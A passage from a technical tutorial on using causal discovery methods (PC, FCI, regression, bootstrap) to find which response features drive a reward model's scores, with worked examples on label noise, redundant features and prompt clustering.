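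Movva and colleagues caution that their estimates are not, in general, causal effects, and another result shows why. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. When the researchers read the examples, the cause appeared to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Relevance was confounding the estimate, and controlling for length could not remove that confounding.

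For a causal graph of a reward model, autoencoders and language models are most useful for finding candidate features that a person would miss. The analyst can then define each candidate in words and measure it separately, so that an arrow from "mentions sustainability" starts at a feature a writer could add or remove.

### Turning a feature into a number

Some features are counts, which a program can measure exactly. Others need only a text pattern, which is how Wang and colleagues detected headings, lists and openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly". Patterns take little compute and give consistent results, but they can miss the meaning. For example, a pattern for "Certainly" also matches "Certainly not".

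Measuring features such as politeness or supporting detail takes judgment, usually from a classifier trained on labelled examples or a language model given written instructions. The simplest format is a yes-or-no question. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead asked a language model which of two texts had more of a property, allowing ties, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. This places every text on a continuous scale, in the same way that a reward model gets scores from choices between pairs. They found that comparing pairs consistently produced better ratings than asking for a value directly.

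To check labels, an analyst has a second labeller, ideally a person, rate a sample of the same responses. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. If two labellers each call 90% of responses polite, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

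Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For numerical ratings, the correlation between the two labellers' ratings serves a similar purpose.

To check their descriptions, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge, from the description alone, which response in a pair had more of the feature. They correlated its answers with the feature's values over 300 pairs, and kept the feature if the correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. They report that most descriptions did well. But with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, so the size of the correlation is worth checking too.

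High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two language models may both rate a response as detailed just because it is long, and their ratings will then agree but be wrong.

### How a noisy label creates a false arrow

Noise in one feature can produce a false arrow for another feature. In case A from the previous section, the score depends directly on detail but not on length, so length and score are independent given detail. Suppose the analyst has only a recorded value of detail, $D^* = D + E$, where the labelling error $E$ has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else.

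True detail has variance 1, so recorded detail has variance 2. The error does not change the covariances, which are 0.6 between length and recorded detail, 1 between score and recorded detail, and 0.6 between length and score. To control for $D^*$, subtract from each variance or covariance the part that $D^*$ accounts for:

$$\text{Cov}(L,S \mid D^*) = 0.6 - \frac{0.6 \times 1}{2} = 0.3,$$

$$\text{Var}(L \mid D^*) = 1 - \frac{0.6^2}{2} = 0.82, \qquad \text{Var}(S \mid D^*) = 2 - \frac{1^2}{2} = 1.5.$$

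The partial correlation between length and score is therefore

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.82 \times 1.5}} \approx 0.27.$$

If detail were labeled exactly, the association between length and score would be 0 after controlling for detail. When the labels contain errors, two responses with the same recorded detail can still differ in true detail, and the longer one usually has more of it, so it usually scores higher. An algorithm that tests for conditional independence will detect an association between length and score that recorded detail can't explain, and will keep a connection between them. A regression also wrongly attributes an effect to length, with coefficients of 0.37 on length and 0.39 on recorded detail, where the true effects are 0 and 1.

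The error does not affect all features equally. In case B, where the score responds only to length, noise in the detail labels does no such damage, because length is a count that the analyst can control for exactly, and the analysis correctly drops detail. Noisy labels therefore tend to favour features that a program can count over features that need judgment. A finding that a reward model responds to length is more suspect if a language model labelled all the competing features.

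Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, because the false association is present in the recorded data and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. The table shows how many responses a standard test at the 5% level needs before it is more likely than not to report the false connection in case A.

| Correlation between two labellers | Noise variance | Partial correlation of length and score | Responses needed for a likely false arrow |
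|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | about 55 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.13 | about 230 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.07 | about 800 |

Averaging several labels helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four labels per response cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 (the second row), and averaging nine gives the third row. The analyst can also correct for the noise directly. The covariance between two independent labels of the same responses estimates the variance of true detail, here 1. Replacing 2 with 1 in the first calculation gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, the correct value. The usual significance thresholds do not apply after this correction, so the analyst has to work out new ones, for example by repeating the whole calculation on resampled responses.

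A yes-or-no label causes a similar problem even when it is never wrong. If the variables in case A are normally distributed and the label records only whether a response has more detail than average, responses with the same label still vary in detail. Their length and score therefore have a correlation of about 0.21. This is a good reason to prefer a continuous rating for any feature that comes in degrees.

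Errors that depend on another feature can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the labeller adds half a unit of detail for every unit of length and makes no other mistake. If two responses have the same recorded detail but one is a unit longer, the longer one has half a unit less true detail, so on average it scores half a point lower. The analyst would conclude that this reward model penalises length, when it ignores length. Averaging labels doesn't help, because every label contains the same error. The analyst can look for this error by having people rate a sample that includes short, detailed responses and long, empty ones.

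### Features that determine one another

Word count and character count are almost the same feature, and including both can remove length's connection to the score from the graph. Many causal discovery algorithms delete the connection between two variables if they find them independent given some of the others. Word count hardly varies among responses with the same character count, so an algorithm may find it independent of the score given character count. It may also find character count independent of the score given word count, and then delete both connections.

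In case B, suppose the reward model responds only to word count, which has a correlation of 0.42 with the score. If word count and character count have a correlation of 0.99, controlling for character count reduces that 0.42 to about 0.07. With 500 responses, a test at the 5% level will miss a correlation this small about 70% of the time, and when it does, the algorithm will delete the connection between word count and score. It will then usually delete the connection between character count and score too, which is correct because character count has no effect of its own. The finished graph will then show no effect of length on the score, even though length is all the reward model responds to in this example.

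If one feature exactly determines another, the second is independent of every other variable given the first, even variables it is directly connected to in the graph. More data doesn't help, because this independence is exact. It violates faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data corresponds to a missing connection in the graph.

The relation can be harder to spot when it involves three features. Suppose total words equal words in prose plus words in lists, and the two parts are independent and have equal variance. The total then has a correlation of only 0.71 with each part. A table of pairwise correlations would not make the redundancy obvious, even though any two of the features determine the third. A better check is to predict each feature from all the others. If the others explain nearly all of its variance, the list contains a redundancy.

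Sometimes one feature implies another, but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that answers about made-up events could score higher with an invented quotation from an official. They then wrote a broader feature themselves, invented details in general, which raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Every invented quotation is also an invented detail, so the quotation feature cannot vary among responses without invented details.

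There are three ways to deal with redundant features. The analyst can drop one, which is best when the difference between them is of no interest. The analyst can also merge them, for example by rescaling word and character counts to the same range and averaging them, so that the arrow describes length in general. The third option is to re-express them. For example, word count and characters per word together contain the same information as word count and character count, but neither determines the other. Re-expressing features makes sense only if a writer could change the new ones separately. A writer can use longer words without using more of them, but the features in the experiments of Blumer and colleagues can't be separated this way, because a number is a multiple of ten exactly when it is both even and a multiple of five.

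### How long the list should be

A short list of features leaves out causes, which can then act as hidden common causes of the features that remain. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest 15 dimensions on which chatbot responses differ. Together these captured 6% of the variance in the differences between the responses' embeddings, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would capture. This probably overstates how much a short list misses for reward models, because the pairs of responses came at random from the whole collection, so much of the variance must be in subject matter, which need not affect any score.

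Movva and colleagues' results are more relevant here because they concern preferences. Their 32 features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). By their calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A few dozen well-chosen features can therefore account for much of what is predictable, but what they miss is large enough to include an important common cause.

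An analyst can run the same comparison on a reward model by using the listed features to predict its scores on new responses. If the predictions are poor, the list is missing a feature or the features combine in a way the prediction method does not allow for. Good predictions are weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a listed feature may predict the score well only because it is correlated with an unlisted one.

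A very long list of features also causes problems. When all the features are yes-or-no and the test compares responses that match on the controls, ten controls split the data into 1,024 groups. A sample of 2,000 responses then has about two per group, too few to detect a relationship within a group. Tests based on correlations need less data per control, but the number of possible tests still grows with the number of features. With 10 features and a score, there are 2,530 ways to test a pair of variables while controlling for at most two others. With 30 features, there are 202,740. An algorithm can skip many of these tests, but it may delete a connection after a single test fails to detect it. With 500 responses, one test at the 5% level detects a true partial correlation of 0.1 only about 60% of the time.

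Longer feature lists also tend to be more repetitive. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features because larger autoencoders produced more redundant, less interpretable features and improved prediction only slightly. However, they expect more varied datasets to need more features.

Given these drawbacks, it makes sense to keep features that could plausibly affect the score or that might explain why another feature correlates with it, and to drop those that barely vary. If a property appears in only 1% of 500 responses, that is five responses, too few for any test to reveal much about it. If the property matters, the analyst can ask for more responses that have it.

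### What else to record

The table also needs columns that describe where each response came from. The prompt is the most important, since it influences both the response and its score. When Wang and colleagues tested formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, lists had no clear advantage across a broad mix of prompts but strongly raised scores for how-to questions. An analysis that pools all prompts could miss such an effect.

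The table should also include the writer of each response. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to the styles of particular language models, so differences in style between writers can confound the effect of length.

How the responses were sampled also determines which features can vary. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were all told to start conversations about values. In one, 21 language models wrote the responses, which differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused. In the other, a single model wrote four responses at a time with instructions to make their values diverse, and these differed more in content. The effect of refusals on a reward model's scores would be easy to study in the first dataset and hard in the second. The analyst should therefore save the sampling settings and any instructions the writer received, including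 those about length, but should not automatically control for everything recorded, as the instruction in case A showed.

Finally, the analyst must choose between raw scores and differences within a prompt. Raw scores from different prompts may have different zero points. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes these offsets, provided the analyst also subtracts each feature's average for that prompt. Taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt has the same effect. However, four responses form six pairs, and any three differences that link all four responses determine the other three, so a test that treats the six as independent will understate the uncertainty.

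Working within prompts also increases labelling noise relative to the true variance. If half the variance in detail comes from the prompt, because some questions call for more detail, subtracting each prompt's average reduces the true variance from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the noise variance at about 1. In case A, controlling for recorded detail would then remove half of the misleading covariance between length and score in the raw data, but only a third of the misleading covariance that remains within prompts.

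## Learning a graph when every important feature is measured

An analyst can try to learn the causal graph from the table of responses, features and scores. The classic method is PC, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which infers the graph from tests of conditional independence. PC assumes that the table contains every common cause of two or more of its variables, so no unlisted property may both affect the score and correlate with a listed feature. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run PC on the scores of a language reward model, so the examples here are the two invented reward models, case A and case B, and studies of related problems.

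### From a full graph to arrows

PC starts with a line between every pair of variables and then deletes lines. If no arrow joins two variables, some set of controls makes them independent, and the direct causes of one of the two will always do. If an arrow does join them, no set of controls makes them independent, as long as faithfulness holds. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, describe the search for such controls:

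1. Test every pair without controls, and delete the line between any two variables that are independent.
2. Test each remaining pair while controlling for one other variable that still has a line to either of them. If the pair is independent, delete the line and record the control.
3. Repeat with two controls, then three, until no variable has enough lines left to supply them.

The remaining lines have no direction. PC adds the first arrowheads by finding colliders. Suppose lines join X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. If Y were the middle of a chain or a fork, only a set of controls that included Y could separate X from Z. So if the controls recorded for X and Z do not include Y, Y must be a collider, and PC draws X → Y ← Z.

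Meek's rules (1995) then add every further arrowhead that follows from these. Each rule excludes a direction that would create either a collider the tests have ruled out or a loop.

- If X → Y and Y – Z, and no line joins X and Z, draw Y → Z. The opposite arrow would make Y a collider.
- If X → Y → Z and X – Z, draw X → Z. The opposite arrow would complete a loop.
- If X – Y, X – V → Y and X – W → Y, and no line joins V and W, draw X → Y. With the opposite arrow, avoiding loops would require V → X and W → X, which would make X a collider.
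- If X – Y and X – V → W → Y, a line joins X and W, and none joins V and Y, draw X → Y. This rule matters only when the analyst has added arrows from outside knowledge.

Some lines may still have no direction when PC finishes. For example, X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent given Y, and no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. They have the same lines and the same colliders (counting only colliders whose two causes have no line between them). PC returns one diagram for the whole class, with an arrow where all its members agree and a plain line where they differ. Kalisch and Bühlmann point out that even infinitely many observations would not narrow the class further.

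Outside knowledge can narrow the set of possible graphs. Tetrad's *PC*, a manual page for a long-established causal discovery program, explains that the analyst can forbid certain arrows or sort the variables into tiers, so that variables in later tiers cannot cause those in earlier ones. For a reward model, the prompt and any instructions to the writer come first, then the features of the response, then the score.

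### Case A by hand

In case A, the length instruction $P$ and the amount of detail $D$ both affect length $L$, and the score $S$ depends only on detail. With exact correlations, sampling error plays no part. To control for one variable $h$, PC can use the formula

$$\rho_{ij\mid h} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ih}\,\rho_{jh}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ih}^2)(1-\rho_{jh}^2)}}.$$

For length and score given detail, the numerator is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.71, which is zero before rounding. The full run takes 13 tests:

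| Pair | Control | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and D | none | 0 | delete |
| P and S | none | 0 | delete |
| P and L | none | 0.60 | keep |
| D and L | none | 0.60 | keep |
| D and S | none | 0.71 | keep |
| L and S | none | 0.42 | keep |
| P and L | D | 0.75 | keep |
| P and L | S | 0.66 | keep |
| D and L | P | 0.75 | keep |
| D and L | S | 0.47 | keep |
| D and S | L | 0.62 | keep |
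| L and S | P | 0.53 | keep |
| L and S | D | 0 | delete |

The lines P – L, D – L and D – S remain. No variable has enough lines left for a test with two controls, so the deletions stop.

PC separated the instruction from detail without controlling for length, so length is a collider: P → L ← D. It separated length from the score only by controlling for detail, so detail is not a collider. None of Meek's rules applies to the line between detail and score, because no arrow points into detail. The output is therefore P → L ← D – S. Whether detail affects the score or the score affects detail cannot be determined from the data, but the analyst knows that a score cannot change a finished response. The final graph is P → L ← D → S, which is correct.

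In case B, where the score depends only on length, the lines P – L, D – L and L – S remain, and length is again a collider between the instruction and detail. Since P → L and no line joins the instruction to the score, Meek's first rule gives L → S, so the data alone are enough to determine this direction.

### Testing independence in a sample

In a real sample, a correlation is almost never exactly zero, so PC needs a test. For a sample partial correlation $r$ from $n$ responses with $k$ controls, the Fisher z test computes

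$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

and rejects independence if $\sqrt{n-k-3}\,|z|$ exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. Suppose that in 500 responses from case A, length and score have a partial correlation of 0.03 given detail. The test statistic is 0.67, so PC deletes the line. For detail and score given length, a value of 0.62 gives a statistic of about 16, and PC keeps the line.

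This test detects only linear relationships. A zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly normal, but not in general. If scores rise with length up to 300 words and then fall at the same rate, the correlation can be zero, and PC would then delete the true arrow from length to score. PC can also keep a false arrow between length and score if detail affects both nonlinearly, because a linear adjustment for detail removes only part of the association that detail creates between them.

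*Causal-learn* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Python library for causal discovery. When all the variables are categorical, the paper recommends the chi-square test or the closely related G-square test. The chi-square test groups the responses by the values of the controls and compares the counts in each group with those expected under independence. For curved relationships, or a mixture of categorical and continuous variables, the paper suggests a kernel test, which checks for associations between many nonlinear functions of the variables.

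Most tables of reward model scores combine a continuous score with some yes-or-no features, so a kernel test is the natural choice. But it is much slower on large samples than a test that assumes linearity, and it usually needs more data to detect a linear relationship. An analyst can run both tests and look closely at any line in the graph where the results differ.

### Responses that share a prompt

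In their standard form, all these tests treat the rows of the table as independent samples from the same distribution. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, because the prompt influences all of them. A question that calls for a long answer makes every response to it longer, so a second response adds less information than a response to a new question would.

The effect on the test can be large. Let $m$ be the number of responses per prompt, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the variance in length and in score that come from the prompt. If length and score are unrelated, sharing prompts multiplies the variance of their sample correlation by

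$$1 + (m-1)ab.$$

With 100 prompts, five responses to each and both shares equal to one half, the factor is 2, so the 500 responses carry as much information as 250 independent ones. A test that treats all 500 as independent will find a false association about 17% of the time at the 5% level. With 25 prompts and 20 responses to each, the rate is about 41%.

Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the features largely solves this. The five differences within a prompt always add up to zero, so the sample size in the Fisher formula is 400, not 500. The subtraction also removes any variable that is the same for every response to a prompt, such as the length instruction. To keep that instruction in the graph, the analyst has to collect responses to the same question under several length instructions.

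*See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2024) dealt with a similar problem in medical records, where some patients had many notes. It averaged the counts of certain words over each patient's notes so that every patient had equal weight. Averaging over the responses to each prompt would not suit a reward model, because it would keep the differences between prompts, which can confound the results, and discard the differences between responses to the same prompt.

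### Arrows into the score as variable selection

Because the score causes none of the features, finding its direct causes is simpler than learning a whole graph. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables such that, once their values are known, the remaining variables give no further information about it. When there are no hidden variables, this set contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects (Mokhtarian, Elahi and colleagues, 2024, *Recursive Causal Discovery*, which uses the term Markov boundary). The score has no effects, so its Markov blanket contains only its direct causes.

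The link to regression takes two steps. If nothing important is missing, the score is a function of its direct causes and of other properties of the text that are unrelated to the listed features. The direct causes then contain all the information in the list about the score:

$$p(S \mid \text{all features}) = p(S \mid \text{direct causes of } S).$$

A feature that is not a direct cause therefore adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the others. A direct cause does add something, because controlling for other features cannot block its arrow into the score. So a feature has an arrow into the score exactly when leaving it out makes the best prediction from all the features worse.

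Finding which features have arrows into the score is the ordinary problem of choosing variables for a regression. To test length, an analyst can fit a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, to all the features, refit it without length, and compare the two models' errors on new responses. If the errors grow without length, length has an arrow into the score. In case A, a linear regression on the instruction, detail and length gives coefficients of 0, 1 and 0. In case B, it gives 0, 0 and 0.6. The nonzero coefficients match the arrows that PC found.

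*Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models* (Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2009) proves a linear version of this result. The paper simplifies PC to test only pairs that include the outcome and control only for variables that might still be direct causes of the outcome. If the outcome has no effects in the graph, faithfulness holds for its correlations, and those correlations are known exactly, the procedure selects all and only the variables with nonzero regression coefficients.

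PC and regression can disagree in small samples. PC deletes a line after a single test fails to reject independence, so it can lose a true arrow when two effects happen to cancel. Regression controls for all the features at once, so its result does not depend on any single small set of controls. But regression becomes imprecise when there are many features or when some nearly duplicate others, and PC's smaller sets of controls can then be an advantage. For a reward model with ten features and several thousand scored responses, regression is usually the simpler and safer way to find the arrows into the score.

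Both methods fail if an important feature is missing. Bühlmann and colleagues give an example with the same structure as case A when detail is unrecorded. PC then finds that the instruction and the score are independent without controlling for length, treats length as a collider, and returns P → L ← S, in which the score causes length. Regression gives length and the instruction the misleading coefficients calculated earlier. If the analyst has forbidden arrows out of the score, PC has to draw L → S, and the output no longer looks wrong. Running PC once without that restriction is therefore useful. The score cannot cause the other variables, so an arrow out of it may indicate a missing common cause, which FCI can represent.

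### What the graph adds

Regression finds the direct causes of the score but does not show how other features affect the score through them. In case B, detail has a regression coefficient of zero, but the graph contains the path D → L → S, which accounts for detail's total effect of 0.36. When all the relationships are linear, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, and a feature's total effect is the sum of these products over all directed paths from the feature to the score.

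Total effects depend on the arrows between features, which PC may leave undecided. Take a third reward model that responds to both features, with $S = D + 0.6L + \text{noise}$, and suppose that the analyst records only detail, length and score. Detail and length have a correlation of 0.6, and PC cannot tell which causes the other:

| | Total effect of detail | Total effect of length |
|---|---|---|
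| If detail causes length | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| If length causes detail | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The direct effects are 1 and 0.6 either way. When a line has no direction, the analyst should calculate the total effect for each graph in the equivalence class and report the range.

Recording the length instruction would show which way the arrow between detail and length runs. The instruction is related to length but not to detail, so length is a collider and the arrow runs from detail to length. This is a good reason to vary the instructions.

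Knowing that the score causes nothing fixes the direction of the lines that touch the score, but it doesn't help direct the lines between features, because none of Meek's rules can use an arrow into the score to direct a line elsewhere. Mokhtarian and colleagues prove that removing a variable with no effects leaves the independences among the others unchanged. The analyst can therefore learn the feature graph without any scores, and can add unscored responses from the same writer and prompts to the sample.

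Tests between two features are also better done without controlling for the score. If detail and length have a correlation of 0.5, each adds one point to the score, and the remaining noise has a variance of 1.5, their partial correlation given the score is zero, so PC would delete a true line between them. The tests in the case A table that control for the score were unnecessary but did no harm.

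### The length of a judge's analysis

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to a language model that rates test questions. Their system, BenchMaker, writes the questions, and a judge, Qwen-Plus, writes an analysis of each one and then rates it. To look for biases in the judge, they had it rate problems from MATH, an established set of maths questions, and assumed that every problem deserved full marks. The ratings should then have been unrelated to anything else.

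The judge's ratings of faithfulness (whether the problem is clear and its answer correct) and alignment (whether the problem tests the intended ability) were both significantly correlated with the difficulty of the problem, the length of the sample and the length of the judge's analysis. After the researchers controlled for the length of the analysis, neither difficulty nor sample length was significantly correlated with either rating. They found similar results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They concluded that harder problems lead to longer samples, which require longer analyses, and that longer analyses lower the faithfulness rating and raise the alignment rating.

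Yuan and colleagues describe their approach as causal learning, but they did not run PC or any other causal discovery algorithm. They calculated ordinary and partial correlations and drew the chain along the strongest ones. PC would also test these partial correlations, and they fit the proposed chain, but they fit other explanations too. Where a result is not significant, the sample may have been too small to detect a weak correlation, so difficulty could still affect the ratings by another route.

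A greater difficulty is that the judge produces both the analysis and the rating. If it detects a possible mistake, it may write more and also give a lower rating. The suspected mistake would then be a common cause of both, and the length of the analysis might have no effect of its own on the rating. An experiment could test this by asking the judge for short and long analyses of the same problems. The question doesn't arise for a reward model that outputs only a number.

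The choice of explanation matters because Yuan and colleagues later compare question generators by regressing the ratings on the generator and the length of the analysis. If real faults in a question lead to longer analyses, controlling for length removes part of the quality difference that the ratings should measure. The researchers did find such faults when they checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand, as six had a wrong answer label or no correct option.

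### Changing the test threshold

The significance level is PC's main setting. A stricter level deletes more lines, because a correlation must be larger to survive. For a test with one control and 500 independent responses, the effect is as follows:

| Significance level | Smallest correlation that survives | Chance of keeping a line with a true correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.115 | 37% |
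| 0.05 | 0.088 | 61% |
| 0.10 | 0.074 | 72% |

The significance level applies to a single test, so it isn't the share of false arrows in the finished graph. PC usually tests a line several times and deletes it if any test finds no significant dependence, so repeated testing can remove both true and false lines. A mistaken deletion can also change later results, because it changes which controls PC tries and which colliders it finds.

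Kalisch and Bühlmann report that PC is "rather insensitive" to the significance level. They tested it on simulations with linear relationships, normal noise and no hidden variables, which meet all of PC's assumptions. In a comparison with two other methods, 91% of the lines that PC found were correct. Features of real responses meet PC's assumptions less well, so its results may be more sensitive to the level.

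Andrews and colleagues compared graphs at levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on real text. They studied how doctors' notes describe patients, using records of 41,886 people. The variables were race, gender and age, the frequency of four categories of words that can undermine a patient's account, and a yes-or-no outcome. They required the outcome to have no effects, as an analyst would for a score. They ran both PC and FCI, and report several links common to the two:

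- race to judgmental and stigmatizing words
- gender to negative words
- evidential words (such as "complains") and stigmatizing words to the outcome

Unusually for real data, part of the correct graph is known here, because the researchers defined the outcome as "yes" whenever a patient was in the top tenth for any of the four categories. All four therefore have a direct arrow into the outcome, and nothing else does. But the researchers' list of common links includes only two of the four arrows. If the list is complete, at least one run missed a true arrow.

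They also ran FCI with insurance type, religion and marital status added, using a looser significance level of 0.15 and the 22,624 patients with complete data. The graph showed a direct arrow from insurance type to the outcome, which they acknowledge is odd because the word categories alone determine the outcome. One possible explanation is that the test adjusted for the word categories linearly, which cannot fully account for an outcome that changes only at the cutoff for the top tenth. Changing the significance level would not reliably fix such an error.

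Before using a reward model's real scores, an analyst can run the same check by making up a score from two or three of the recorded features, adding noise, and seeing whether PC finds the right arrows at each level. With the real scores, the arrows that appear at every level are the least sensitive to the setting, and the analyst should report the others as uncertain.

### Bootstrap edge frequencies

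The bootstrap measures how much a graph depends on the sample. The analyst draws responses at random from the table, with replacement, to build a new table of the same size. The analyst then runs PC on the new table, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and calculates the share of graphs that contain each line and each arrowhead. If several responses share a prompt, the analyst should draw whole prompts with all their responses, because drawing responses separately would make the graph look more stable than it is.

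It is tempting to read a frequency of 90% as a 90% probability that the arrow is real, but it largely restates the strength of the original test. If keeping a line depends on one test at the 5% level, its p-value in the original sample roughly determines its frequency:

| Original p-value | Share of resampled graphs with the line |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

A line between two independent variables appears in about 17% of resampled graphs on average, not 5%, because each resample adds random variation to the chance correlation already in the original data.

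A line can also have a high frequency because every resample repeats the same error. In the earlier example, noise in the labels for detail left a false partial correlation of 0.27 between length and score, so nearly every resample of 500 responses would contain the false line. A missing common cause or an unsuitable test can produce equally stable mistakes.

Closely related features can also lower each other's frequencies. If word count and character count are both on the list, PC may connect the score to word count in 55% of the graphs and to character count in the other 45%. Neither connection looks reliable, even though every graph has one of them. The analyst should therefore also count how often the score is connected to any feature in a closely related group.

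## Learning a graph when important features may be missing

When the analyst left detail out of the table in case A, PC drew an arrow from the score to length, because it assumes that no common cause is missing. FCI (fast causal inference) uses the same kind of independence tests but allows any number of unmeasured common causes, and it marks the parts of the graph that the data do not determine. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson showed in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013, first appeared in 1995) that independence tests can sometimes establish that one variable causes another, or that it does not, even when important variables are missing.

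As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run FCI on the scores of a language reward model. The evidence on how it would perform comes from worked examples, simulations, image classifiers and a related study of language-model judges.

### Arrowheads, tails and circles

Like PC, FCI starts by deleting lines and finding colliders. When there are hidden common causes, PC may fail to delete a line because the variables it needs to control for have no line to either end. FCI therefore makes a second pass that controls for more distant variables, then looks for colliders again, as *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles, Latent Variables* (2018) describes. These extra tests can make FCI too slow for large graphs, so *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) proposes a faster variant. Speed is less of a concern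 for a graph with only ten features and a score.

FCI then applies rules until none of them changes the graph. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), the original rules could find every arrowhead that the independences justify, and six later rules made the set complete. If the tests made no mistakes, FCI would find everything that the independences imply about the graph.

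Each end of a line has its own mark. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, and a tail (a plain end) means that it does. A circle means that some graphs compatible with the data have an arrowhead there and others have a tail.

As with PC, the analyst specifies that the score causes no feature, so FCI puts an arrowhead at the score's end of every line. Only the mark at the feature's end is then in question. For a feature $Z$ and a score $S$, there are four possible results:

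| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → S | The feature causes the score |
| Z ↔ S | The feature does not cause the score, but the two share an unmeasured common cause |
| Z o→ S | The feature causes the score, or they share an unmeasured common cause, or both |
| No line | The feature and the score are independent given some set of the other variables |

Z → S means that Z causes S directly or indirectly, so the effect may run through properties that are not on the list. Z ↔ S means that a common cause of Z and S is missing, but does not show what it is. The analyst has to look for it, for example by reading responses of similar length with very different scores.

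### Cases A and B without detail

In both cases, the writer's length instruction $P$ and the amount of detail $D$ affect length $L$. The score responds only to detail in case A and only to length in case B. Suppose the analyst records the instruction, length and score but not detail. These are the exact correlations:

| | Case A: score responds to detail | Case B: score responds to length |
|---|---|---|
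| P and L | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L and S | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| P and S | 0 | 0.25 |
| P and S, controlling for L | −0.35 | 0 |
| FCI's result | P o→ L ↔ S | P o→ L → S |

Claassen and Heskes (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Constraint Based Causal Inference*, restate the logic of such algorithms as two rules, which are enough for this example:

- If two variables become independent only when one controls for a third, the third causes at least one of them.
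- If two variables become dependent only when one controls for a third, the third causes neither of them.

In case A, the instruction and the score are independent overall but correlate at −0.35 among responses of equal length. Length therefore causes neither. Length and the score still correlate, and the score cannot cause length, so they must share a cause that is missing from the table. FCI returns L ↔ S, which is correct because detail affects both length and the score.

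In case B, the instruction and the score correlate at 0.25, but not among responses of equal length. Length must therefore cause the instruction, the score or both. We can't tell which from the correlations alone, because they would be the same if length caused the instruction and a hidden property caused both length and the score. FCI therefore returns L o→ S at first. But the writer received the instruction before writing, so length cannot have caused it. Once the analyst adds this fact, FCI returns L → S.

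This arrow also rules out a hidden common cause of length and score. If there were one, the instruction and the score would be associated among responses of equal length, as they are in case A.

*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) proves that FCI still draws no false conclusions when a known time order is added in this way, provided the order and the test results are correct. It is not known whether the existing rules extract everything the time order implies, so FCI may sometimes leave a circle that a better rule would resolve.

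### When FCI misses a weak correlation

The two results differ only because the instruction and the score correlate in one case and not in the other. To detect a correlation of 0.25 with 80% probability at the 5% level, a test needs about 120 independent responses. With that many, it still misses the correlation in 20% of samples. FCI then deletes the line between the instruction and the score without controlling for length, treats length as a collider, and returns L ↔ S. That result is correct for case A, but here it falsely rules out an effect of length on the score.

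Weaker effects make this mistake more likely. Suppose one unit of length adds 0.2 points instead of 0.6, and the score's variance is still 2. Length and the score then correlate at 0.14, and the instruction and the score at 0.08. With 500 responses, a test detects the first correlation 89% of the time and the second about 48%. The second is always weaker in an example like this, because it equals the first multiplied by the correlation between the instruction and length. Before trusting a ↔, the analyst should check whether the sample was large enough to detect a correlation that small.

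Claassen and Heskes measured how often FCI makes such errors. They generated 1,000 random causal models, hid some common causes, and gave FCI 10,000 data points on the six remaining variables. With error-free tests, FCI would have found an average of 2.0 tails per graph. It actually reported 0.4 of these as tails and 0.9 as arrowheads, and it missed the rest by leaving a circle or deleting the line. FCI therefore marked true causes as non-causes more than twice as often as it marked them as causes.

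Arrowheads were also unreliable. FCI produced 8.6 per graph, of which 3.5 were justified. Most of the others should have been circles. A more cautious version of FCI, which marks a collider only if all the relevant tests give the same result, produced 5.7 arrowheads, of which 3.2 were justified. With reward model scores, unlike in these simulations, the arrowheads at the score are known in advance. But the marks at the feature ends, which show whether a feature causes the score or shares a common cause with it, are still subject to the same errors.

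### What a definite arrow requires

FCI could draw L → S in case B because the table contained a variable that moved length and was related to the score only through length. In general, the simplest way to get a definite arrow from a feature to the score is to have another variable that meets three conditions:

1. It is associated with the feature.
2. The feature does not cause it.
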